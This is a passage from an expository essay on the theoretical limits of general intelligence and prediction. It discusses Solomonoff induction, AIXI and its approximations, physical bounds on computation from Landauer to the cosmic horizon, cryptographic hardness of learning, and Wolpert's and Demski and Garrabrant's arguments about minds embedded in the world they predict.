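The theorem is less discouraging for patterns that are reasonably quick to produce. Legg describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps (from some point on). It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using the first that fits. Putnam's argument still yields a sequence this predictor can't learn, but computing that sequence requires running the very slow predictor at every step, which takes longer than the limit allows. So the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are ones that Legg calls practically impossible to compute.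 However, the short predictor could itself need around 2^202 steps, a number with 61 digits, by the hundredth bit.

Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can express the statement "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n". Beyond some value of n, the system can't prove that statement about any predictor, even though infinitely many predictors satisfy it. The proof uses a program that searches all possible proofs for one that establishes the statement for a given n, and then prints the predictor named in it. This program can be short, because besides a fixed part it only has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor that must be about n bits long. That is a contradiction for large n, so the search must fail.

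Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of language and formal system this happens at around n = 1,000. He concludes that beyond some point very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment, and that the same goes for agents, which have to predict the rewards their actions will bring. The theorem rules out proofs only of this sweeping guarantee. Weaker guarantees can still be proved, including Legg's own for sequences that don't take too long to compute.

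### A version that a computer could run

Hutter also designed a limited version of AIXI that a computer can run, called AIXItl. It considers only agents whose programs are at most l bits long and take at most t computation steps to choose each action. Each agent must also output an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl accepts an agent only if it finds a proof that the agent's estimates are never too high. To choose each action, AIXItl runs all the accepted agents and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

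No agent within the limits can do better than AIXItl by this standard, provided that a short enough proof about that agent exists. But AIXItl needs roughly 2^l × t steps for every action, on top of a huge search for proofs at the start. With l = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it may have to run 2^100 candidate programs, or about 10^30, before every move, and each extra bit doubles that number. Any useful program is far longer than 100 bits, and the universe doesn't have enough energy or time to run AIXItl with l anywhere near the size of ordinary software.

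The long running time comes from checking every candidate program, not from the details of Hutter's design. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a simpler approximation for prediction, which gives each program a share of the running time that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. It can compete with any program that is both short and fast, but its running time also grows exponentially with the length of the program it has to match.

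AIXItl is also a program, so Putnam's argument applies to it. It gets closer to AIXI as l and t increase, but for any fixed l and t there are computable worlds it will never learn.

### The choice of language

The weights depend on the programming language of the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. For prediction, changing the language adds only the length of a translator to the bound, but the translator can be arbitrarily long. Someone could design a language in which the shortest program prints the complete works of Shakespeare, and a learner using it would start by predicting that text.

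A predictor recovers from a bad language because the data keep arriving whatever it predicts, but an agent may not. Leike and Hutter show that a set of starting weights, which they call a dogmatic prior, can be chosen to make AIXI follow any computable rule, such as "always press the left button".

The weights favour a world that behaves normally as long as AIXI obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and this world has 99% of the weight. The expected reward for disobeying is then at most about 0.01, because only the worlds that share the remaining 1% could give any. AIXI obeys as long as the expected reward for obeying is higher than that. Because it obeys, it never sees evidence that disobeying wouldn't end its rewards, so the weight on this world stays at 99%.

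An agent with such a prior can do worse than one that acts at random. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, the rule AIXI follows might get only every third bit right, while tossing a coin would get half of them right. The language responsible for this is fairly close to an ordinary one, since in the example it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written in the ordinary language. Leike and Hutter think such languages should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

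The measure of intelligence has the same weakness. AIXI gets the top score only if it and the measure use the same language. If they use different languages, AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score, and in some languages an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

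More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a world at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that world were real. An agent that explores like this will sometimes press the right button and learn whether the threat is real, though it will suffer the harm if it is. Exploring also reduces its reward, and an agent that never wants to miss anything has to keep exploring forever. Leike and Hutter list it as impossible for any agent's behaviour to converge on the optimum in every computable world. An agent called BayesExp, which explores on purpose, meets a weaker standard by bringing its average shortfall down towards zero. But that standard only compares an agent with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent can meet it by walking into a trap it can never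 leave. BayesExp also has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

So the second reading has an ideal that satisfies it for prediction, but nobody has found an equally good one for action, even with unlimited computing power. (AIXI has a further difficulty with worlds that contain AIXI itself, since it lies outside the class of programs it considers.)

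### An ideal relative to what the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the problem of language by abandoning an absolute measure of simplicity. They define the ideal learner relative to its "information vantage point", meaning all the information it already has. Programs may look up this information, and only the instructions for finding and using it count towards their length. Similarly, someone who wants to convey the text of *Hamlet* to a reader who owns a copy can give the title instead of writing out the play.

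This makes a large difference to the bound. Suppose a rival uses a 100-megabyte weather-forecasting program. The total prediction loss of standard Solomonoff induction could exceed the rival's by up to 800 million bits. If the learner already has a copy of the program, that limit falls to about the length of the file's address. The choice of language also matters less, because a learner with access to a better language can look up a translator for it.

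Their main theorem goes further by limiting the learner's extra penalty against any rival to the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks, plus a constant. Length alone doesn't help a rival, since even an endless table of random numbers in its code adds nothing to the bound if the numbers are unrelated to the data. They also prove that a short program can't be relied on to create information about the data from scratch, even with the help of random numbers. So to do much better than the ideal learner, a rival must have some of that information built in from the start.

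This is a good reply to the complaint that the constants in the prediction bound are arbitrary. It doesn't remove them completely, since the theorem still needs a common reference machine, but that can be a simple machine everyone agrees on. This reply also gives each learner a different ideal, which is close to what Leike and Hutter meant by a relative theory. The theorem covers predictions stated as odds, so it doesn't show that an agent with a dogmatic prior would ever press the other button.

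### Whether the method deserves to be called universal

Sterkenburg doubts that we should call Solomonoff induction universal. Putnam asked for a method that detects every computable pattern and is itself computable. Solomonoff induction meets the first condition, and computers can at least approximate it, so one could call it the best compromise between the two. Sterkenburg replies that if these really are requirements, a compromise does not satisfy them, and we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method.

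He is also sceptical about the role of simplicity. The learner eventually succeeds in every computable world because it gives each one some weight. Any other set of positive weights would also work eventually, including one that favoured long programs over short ones for the first billion places on the list. Program length affects the size of the bound for a particular world, but not the guarantee of eventual success. So the mathematics supports Occam's razor less than its admirers tend to claim.

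His third doubt is about using Solomonoff induction as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate, as in recent work that trains neural networks to imitate it. Any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference machine and time limit. No approximation that a computer can run learns every computable pattern, which is the property that made the ideal special. Sterkenburg thinks that, without further guidance, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible".

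That seems too harsh on approximations that come with a guarantee. The one Ebtekar and colleagues describe competes with every program that is short and fast enough, and a larger computing budget lets it match more programs, so a user can at least compare two budgets this way. But Sterkenburg is right that the guarantee always has a limit, and that the limit depends on the language and information the designer started with.

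On the second reading, a totally general predictor is a well-defined mathematical object, but no program can be one, even with unlimited time and memory. Whether this also rules out a physical mind depends on whether physics is computable. If it is, Putnam's construction applies to people too. For anyone who predicted bits forever, there would be some computable sequence they never learned, and a program that simulated their brain could print it.

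## What the memory, time and energy of the universe allow

The third reading limits a learner to the resources of this universe. Physicists have estimated how much computing those resources allow, using limits on erasing information, on the speed of computing and on storage.

### The limits and their formulas

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer at temperature T must give off at least this much heat for every bit it erases:

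k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. This minimum exists because the basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. When a memory cell that held either a 0 or a 1 is reset to 0, the difference between those two states must be preserved somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

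Flipping a bit loses no information, since a second flip restores it, so in principle it doesn't have to dissipate any energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps like this one, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit therefore doesn't by itself limit the number of steps, but it does apply when a computer has to clear errors or reuse its memory.

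Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found a limit that applies to reversible steps as well. A quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ operations per second,

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Dividing the energy among a thousand processors makes each of them a thousand times slower, so parallel computing doesn't raise the total. The computer needs to have the energy but doesn't have to use it up.

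Memory depends on how many distinguishable states a system can be in. With W states it can store log₂ W bits, and physicists already measure W by means of entropy, S, so the maximum is S / (k_B ln 2) bits. Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit that doesn't depend on what the system is made of. If it has energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, it can store at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. Black holes reach this limit, and the amount they store is proportional to the area of their surface. The holographic principle extends this to any region with a surface area A:

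A / (4 × ℓ² × ln 2) bits,

where ℓ is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. Doubling the radius of a region multiplies the limit by four, although its volume grows eightfold. This last formula is less secure than the others, because physicists don't yet have a complete quantum theory of gravity.

### One kilogram and the observable universe

Lloyd applies these limits to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, about 9 × 10^16 joules, it could perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second and store about 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

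Nobody is likely to build such a computer. To use all its memory, its matter would have to turn into radiation at almost 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second.

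Bekenstein's formula gives a limit of about 10^42 bits for the same litre, so the actual maximum can be far below the formula's limit. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole would reach Bekenstein's limit, but only because the radius R would shrink to about 10^−27 metres, which lowers the limit. The black hole could store 3.827 × 10^16 bits and would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates the energy in the observable universe by multiplying the density of matter by the volume from which light has had time to reach us. The result, about 10^68 joules, is enough for about 10^102 operations per second, or about 10^120 operations over the roughly 3 × 10^17 seconds since the Big Bang. The matter could store about 10^90 bits if it were all converted to radiation, which has the most entropy. Including whatever gravity itself might store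 raises this to about 10^120 bits. Lloyd leaves out factors such as 2 and π, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

A somewhat larger figure comes from the horizon that surrounds every observer in a universe whose expansion is accelerating. Signals sent today from beyond it will never reach the observer. The area formula gives this horizon a capacity of about 3 × 10^122 bits. That number follows from equations in *Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Krauss and Starkman, but the paper's estimate of what an observer could process is less than a hundredth of that.

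Searching through programs uses up such a budget even when the programs are short. If AIXItl considered programs of up to 400 bits (50 characters of text), it could use 10^120 operations before its first move.

### Functions that no memory can hold

A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, can form 2^400 pictures, or about 2.6 × 10^120. If a rule sorts every one of these pictures into "yes" or "no" without any pattern, a mind can store the rule only as a table with one bit for each picture, which would take roughly all the memory in the observable universe. In general, an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n binary inputs needs 2^n bits.

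| Memory | Bits | Inputs of an arbitrary function it could store |
|---|---|---|
| The synapses of a human brain (LeCun's estimate) | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| One kilogram in one litre | 2.13 × 10^31 | 104 |
| All matter in the observable universe | 10^90 | 298 |
| The same, with gravity | 10^120 | 398 |
| The cosmic horizon | 3 × 10^122 | 406 |

A universe with a thousand times as much memory could handle only about ten more inputs. A cleverer encoding wouldn't help either, because a memory of B bits has only 2^B states and so can't represent more than 2^B different functions.

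The estimate for the brain comes from LeCun, who uses this kind of counting to argue that human intelligence is specialized. In the AI Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*, he starts with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres for each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different inputs, a number with 301,030 digits. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those inputs into "yes" and "no", though in the interview he mistakenly gives the number of inputs instead. In a post on X in December 2025, he compared the number of ways to sort the inputs with the number the synapses could encode. A hundred trillion synapses with 32 bits each hold 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so the brain can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of them.

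*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes the same point without the numbers and concludes that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way".

The counting is correct, but it isn't a good reason to single out humans. A mind that used every bit the horizon allows would raise the limit only from 51 inputs to 406, while the optic nerve has a million. If this limit makes a mind narrow, every physical mind is narrow, and a brain the size of the universe is barely less narrow than a human brain. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, nearly all the functions in the count have no pattern for a mind to miss.

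Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. That would be a serious problem for a mind that had to prepare for every task in advance, but a learner can keep one general method and spend its energy on the tasks that come up.

According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied to LeCun that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. But learning some computable patterns would take more time, memory or data than the universe has, even when short programs can generate them.

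### Patterns hidden by cryptography

If a function has a short program, a mind can store the program instead of a table of the function's values, and it can favour short programs when it learns, as Solomonoff induction does. Memory is rarely the difficulty for such functions, but finding the right program among all the short ones can be far harder than storing it.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a few random bits, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. Encryption software depends on them. If the seed has 1,024 bits and the generator takes 5,000, a program of about 6,000 bits can print a million bits of output, and an ordinary computer can run it in a moment. By Goertzel's definition, the program is a pattern in the output with an intensity of about 0.994.

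Solomonoff induction would learn it with a total penalty of about 6,000 bits, plus the usual constant. Someone who knew the generator but not the seed would need even less data. After 1,100 bits of output, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about 1 in 10^23, so the data already determine the rest of the output, and the only remaining task is to find the seed.

Trying every seed would take 2^1024 trials, or about 10^308. Even if each trial took only one operation, that would be 10^188 times as many operations as the observable universe could have performed in its history. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum search method that needs only about the square root of the number of trials. It would take about 10^154 steps, which is still 10^34 times more than the universe could have performed. Even with Grover's method, searching for an 800-bit seed would exceed that limit.

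Legg's short predictor for quickly produced sequences doesn't get around the physical limits, because it is allowed unlimited time to compute. A pseudorandom sequence can be produced quickly, but as far as anyone knows, working out from its output which program produced it would take far too long to be feasible.

The weak point in this argument is "as far as anyone knows", because some generators do have shortcuts. One simple kind makes each new bit by adding up a fixed selection of the previous 1,024 bits and recording whether the sum is odd or even. Its output can look random, but someone who has seen 2,048 bits can work out the selection by ordinary algebra and predict the rest. Cryptographers know of no such shortcut for good generators, but nobody has proved that none exists. A proof would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check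 is also quick to solve. Finding a seed is such a problem, because anyone can check a proposed seed quickly by running the generator.

In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali (1986) showed that a good pseudorandom generator can be used to build a whole function that looks random, not just a sequence. They start with a generator whose output is twice as long as its seed. Each half of the output becomes a new seed, and repeating this produces a branching tree. To find the function's value for an input such as 0110, one follows the tree from the top, going left for 0 and right for 1, and reads the string at the end of the path.

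With 400 levels, this tree gives a "yes" or "no" for every picture on the 20-by-20 grid if we keep only the first bit of each string. The function's full table would fill the universe, but the seed takes up 128 bytes, and finding one value takes only 400 runs of the generator. The three authors proved that if the generator is secure, no efficient procedure can distinguish the function from a patternless one, even if it can query the function on any inputs.

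Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant (1994) applied this idea to machine learning in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. Their learner sees examples that a hidden rule has sorted into two groups, then has to sort new examples by the same rule. The rules come from public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it.

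To make a training example, someone encrypts a random message and labels the ciphertext with the message's last bit. The rule is short for anyone with the private key, who can decrypt the ciphertext and read off the bit. A learner that predicted new labels even slightly better than chance would have found a way to attack the cipher. Kearns and Valiant showed that fairly small logical formulas and machines with a modest number of internal states can encode rules like this.

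Their results assume that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard. Peter Shor found in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, so a generator that relies on the difficulty of factoring hides its pattern only from ordinary computers. Nobody has found a comparable quantum attack on some other kinds of generator.

Cryptography also illustrates the lock-and-key error in the fourth reading. For every 1,024-bit seed, there is a possible mind that has that seed built in and would recognise its sequence immediately, but no mind could store all 10^308 seeds. It's also doubtful that a mind born with the right seed has found anything. Ebtekar and colleagues count a method that needs a specific random seed as inaccessible to us.

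Patterns like this could exist in nature too. LeCun points out in the interview that we learn very little about the complete state of a gas from a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, and that physicists call what we don't know entropy. He thinks the molecules might well be moving with a strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive. He offers no evidence for this, but if the structure were as well hidden as a good generator's, probably no physically possible experiment would reveal it.

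### Computing forever

Lloyd's 10^120 operations cover only the past. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a civilization could go on thinking forever with a finite supply of energy. Landauer's minimum energy is proportional to temperature, and an expanding universe keeps getting colder. If each thought takes place at half the temperature of the one before, the total energy is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... times that of the first thought, which never exceeds 2 times. The thoughts become slower and slower, but the time available is unlimited. Dyson also proposed long periods of hibernation, since a very cold mind has trouble getting rid of even a little heat.

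Krauss and Starkman reply that accelerating expansion puts a floor under the temperature. If a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, drives the acceleration, the horizon gives off faint radiation at a temperature of

ħH / (2πk_B),

where H is the rate of expansion. This is only about 3 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, but cooling a computer below it would use energy. Dyson's costs would therefore stop shrinking.

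The available energy is also finite. Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines can send radiation back from only an eighth of the volume within the horizon, and the expansion of the universe reduces the energy of that radiation to an eighth on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed per bit gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Processing the matter where it is and sending home only the results would yield about a sixth as much. Krauss and Starkman calculate that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't continue for more than 600 years. Doubling every 18 months for that long would mean 400 doublings, which would multiply computing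 power by about 10^120.

A mind that waits will also have less to learn from. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman estimate that in 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have stretched light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies by a factor of more than 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, the wavelength of that light will be longer than the distance across the horizon. Any pattern in the arrangement of distant galaxies will then be detectable only in old records.

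Reversible computing might avoid the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls it "highly promising" for a civilization that wants to last forever. But a computer with finite memory and no new information can perform only a finite number of different computations before it repeats itself. Krauss and Starkman add that any mind that observes the world must eventually erase old memories to make room for new ones, and erasure can't be reversible. Hibernation can't continue forever either, because it requires an alarm clock, and every alarm clock eventually fails.

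Krauss and Starkman believe that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy, even if the universe's expansion does not accelerate. Dyson disagreed, arguing that his scheme could still work with analog computers, which use continuous quantities instead of bits. Lloyd thinks such computers obey similar limits. In any case, *The Beginning and the End* accepts that Dyson's scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

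How long life can last depends partly on what causes the universe's expansion to accelerate. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* considers alternatives to a cosmological constant, such as quintessence, a form of energy that changes over time. In some of these cases, the horizon's radiation cools just fast enough for life to continue indefinitely. Memory would still be finite, because the expansion would carry away the material for building more.

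With endless time, a computer could still find the 1,024-bit seed. It needs only a few thousand bits of memory to count through the seeds and test each one, and it would find the right one within 10^308 steps. So our inability to find that seed depends on how long the universe allows computation to continue, as well as on cryptography. Endless time wouldn't help with a seed too long to fit in memory, or with a patternless function of 500 inputs.

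### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Hypercomputation means computing something that no program can compute, usually by completing infinitely many steps. The simplest proposal is a machine that takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, and so on, finishing after two seconds. Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, halving the time for a step doubles the energy it needs. The first step needs only about 10^−34 joules, but the 340th would need more energy than Krauss and Starkman's machines could ever collect.

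In *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986) and later work, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a computer in a universe that ends by collapsing could draw energy from the collapse and complete infinitely many operations before the end. As such a universe shrinks, its radiation gets hotter, so the number of operations per second grows without limit.

Lloyd shows that this isn't enough by itself. In his model the energy of the radiation is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the time left. So the last quarter of a second allows half as many operations as the last full second, the last sixteenth of a second allows a quarter as many, and the total is finite. An infinite total would require the energy to grow at least as fast as 1/t. Tipler hoped to get extra energy from an uneven collapse, but Lloyd thinks quantum gravity makes an infinite number of operations unlikely. The universe also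 shows no sign of collapsing, and Krauss and Starkman consider the evidence for endless expansion overwhelming.

A stranger proposal uses Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, which are solutions to Einstein's equations named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. In these spacetimes, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer on a different path takes only a finite time to reach a point where the computer's entire history is in the past. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the observer reaches that point without receiving a signal, the program never stops. This would solve the halting problem, and with enough such answers the observer could carry out Solomonoff induction to any accuracy. This is the only proposal in this section that would provide what the second reading's ideal predictor needs.

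The standard equations for a rotating black hole describe a spacetime of this kind, with the computer in orbit outside and the observer falling in. But the observer would receive an eternity's worth of outside light in a finite time, at higher and higher energies. That radiation would probably kill the observer and might destroy the region inside the black hole that the method depends on. Real black holes also evaporate, so the computer would have only a finite time to send its signals. The computer would need unlimited memory to run an arbitrary program, and if Krauss and Starkman are right about the universe's expansion, it would run out of energy after processing about 10^120 bits.

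## Limits on a mind that is part of the world it predicts

A mind with unlimited time and energy would still be one part of the universe it was trying to predict. Its memory would use some of the universe's matter, and its predictions would be events that could change what happens later. A larger computer would have the same limits because it would also be part of the universe.

### Fitting the world into one of its parts

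Suppose a toy world consists of three switches, two of which serve as a mind's memory. The third switch can be on or off whatever the memory holds, so each of the memory's four states is compatible with two states of the world, and the mind can't tell those two apart. Adding a fourth switch to the memory gives it eight states, but the world then has sixteen, so each memory state is still compatible with two states of the world.

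Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it develops deterministically or by chance. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) explains that this is because two states of the system look identical to the observer if they differ only in parts outside the observer.

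No mind can hold an uncompressed copy of a world that contains it, but it might hold a compressed one. If the universe had simple laws and a simple beginning, a short program could describe it completely. Self-description is also possible in this sense, since a program can print its own full source code. The size argument therefore only rules out knowing all the detail that has no shorter description. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that a mind smaller than its world could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions and still work out only roughly what they lead to.

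### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and choose a different route to prove it wrong. If there are two possible routes and the map shows the northern one, they will take the southern one. Any map the mapmaker publishes will be wrong, although anyone who sees the map and keeps quiet can predict the route with certainty.

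Izolda Takács traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no predictor can fully predict itself. The physicist Donald MacKay applied it to free choice in 1960, claiming that a prediction about a person can't take account of the effect of that person learning it. This is wrong as a general claim. Suppose a traffic service forecasts how many drivers will use a bridge, and some drivers stay away when they hear the forecast. If the service announces x thousand drivers, 9 − x/2 thousand come. A forecast of 8,000 would be wrong, because only 5,000 would come, but a forecast of 6,000 would be right. Control engineers routinely deal with this sort of feedback. The mapmaker can't make a correct forecast and announce it, because the builders would respond to any announced forecast in a way that made it false.

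Determinism means only that the present fixes the future, not that someone inside the world could announce it. The road builders' actions could therefore be fully determined, and Takács's conclusion that determinism contradicts itself doesn't follow.

### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, turned the self-prediction argument into mathematics. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on that set:

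- The setup, X, is how someone has configured the device in a given history, including the question they have put to it.
- The conclusion, Y, is the device's answer in that history, "yes" or "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ be any quantity with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Does Γ equal γ?" in every history with that setup.

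The definition doesn't mention time, so it covers observation and memory as well as prediction. It also requires very little. The table, adapted from an example in Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), shows a universe with only three possible histories.

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
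| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?" Setup 2 always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?", because it occurs only in history b. So this device infers the sky, even though it never answers "yes" when asked about clouds. Wolpert counts even answers that are right by accident, which makes it more striking when devices fail.

For every device there is some yes-or-no quantity that it can't infer, such as its own conclusion. To infer its own conclusion, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" A "yes" would be wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and a "no" would be wrong because it did.

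The question can be asked without mentioning the device. In a deterministic universe, each state the universe could be in at 11 o'clock with the device showing "yes" leads to a particular state at noon. Before 11, the device is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside this collection of noon states. Because the laws never turn two different states into the same state, the universe will be outside the collection exactly when the device has answered "no", so either answer will be wrong.

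The device fails even if its program contains the correct answer, or if it gives its answer after the event. Wolpert's result doesn't depend on assumptions about chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light, and it holds even if the device can compute things that no program can. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything and all the forces at work, and so could see the entire future. Wolpert concludes that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong even about a deterministic universe. Adding a second device to answer the questions the first can't doesn't help, because the two together form a larger device with its own unanswerable question.

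For any single quantity, though, the definition allows a device that infers it. A bystander who reads the device's display can report its answer. The device's owner can also record the answer and report it correctly a minute later, because the later report is a separate conclusion.

Wolpert's other main theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other in at least one possible history. Suppose someone asks Bob "Is Alice answering yes?" and asks Alice "Is Bob answering no?" If Bob correctly says "yes", Alice is also saying "yes", so she is wrong about Bob. If Bob correctly says "no", Alice is also saying "no", and she is wrong again.

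The two devices could always be right if one switch set them both up, so that both received the "yes" question or both received the "no" question. But if coin tosses choose the two questions independently, the questions will differ half the time, and then exactly one answer will be right. Bob and Alice can therefore be right at most 75% of the time on average. Wolpert proves a more general limit on the product of two devices' accuracies, which resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in form.

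So in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. Strong inference is a stricter relation. To strongly infer a second device, the first must be able to force it into any chosen setup and then answer correctly about its conclusion, much as a universal computer can run another computer's programs. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

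### Why AIXI cannot model itself

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable world, can't represent its own place in a world. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game, who can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he only sees the screen and presses the buttons from outside the game.

The mathematics has the same separation. AIXI considers only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's own behavior this way. If two AIXI agents play against each other, each is part of the other's world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the true world is then one that neither agent has considered.

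Even when the true world is not one of those AIXI considers, there is still a limit on how much more penalty its predictions can incur than those of any computable predictor. But Demski and Garrabrant note that its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, that events to which it gives a probability of 60% may not happen 60% of the time, and that it may get causes wrong. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well also don't cover this case, because they assume that the true world is one it considers.

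An obvious repair is to treat the agent's actions as part of the data, so that Solomonoff induction predicts actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They test it on perhaps the simplest possible world, where each observation copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the copy never settles at 100%.

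Those action sequences are uncomputable and were picked for the proof because they cause trouble. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic world in the class if its probabilities, which don't always add up to 1, are rescaled so that they do. Whether this works for worlds that involve chance is an open problem.

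An agent's knowledge of itself can also interfere with its choices. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 divides zero by zero. An agent that instead searches for proofs about the results of its actions can do worse. Given enough time, one such agent proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

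### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can answer such questions about programs, but not about machines that consult the oracle. Questions about those machines require a stronger oracle, questions about machines that consult the stronger oracle require a still stronger one, and so on without end.

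In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, which avoids this hierarchy. It answers questions about whether a machine prints 1 with probability above some number p, even if the machine consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine is more than 50% likely to print 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered "yes", the machine would print 0, and if it always answered "no", the machine would print 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time at random, the machine is exactly 50% likely to print 1, and at exactly 50% the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Players of rock-paper-scissors avoid a similar paradox by choosing each move at random a third of the time.

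Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used the reflective oracle to construct agents that can reason about one another. The "grain of truth" is the positive probability that a learner must assign to the other players' actual behaviour. Their agent considers every world that a machine with access to the oracle can produce. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the best agent for this class of worlds is itself such a machine, so the class includes worlds with other agents of equal power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends the method and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

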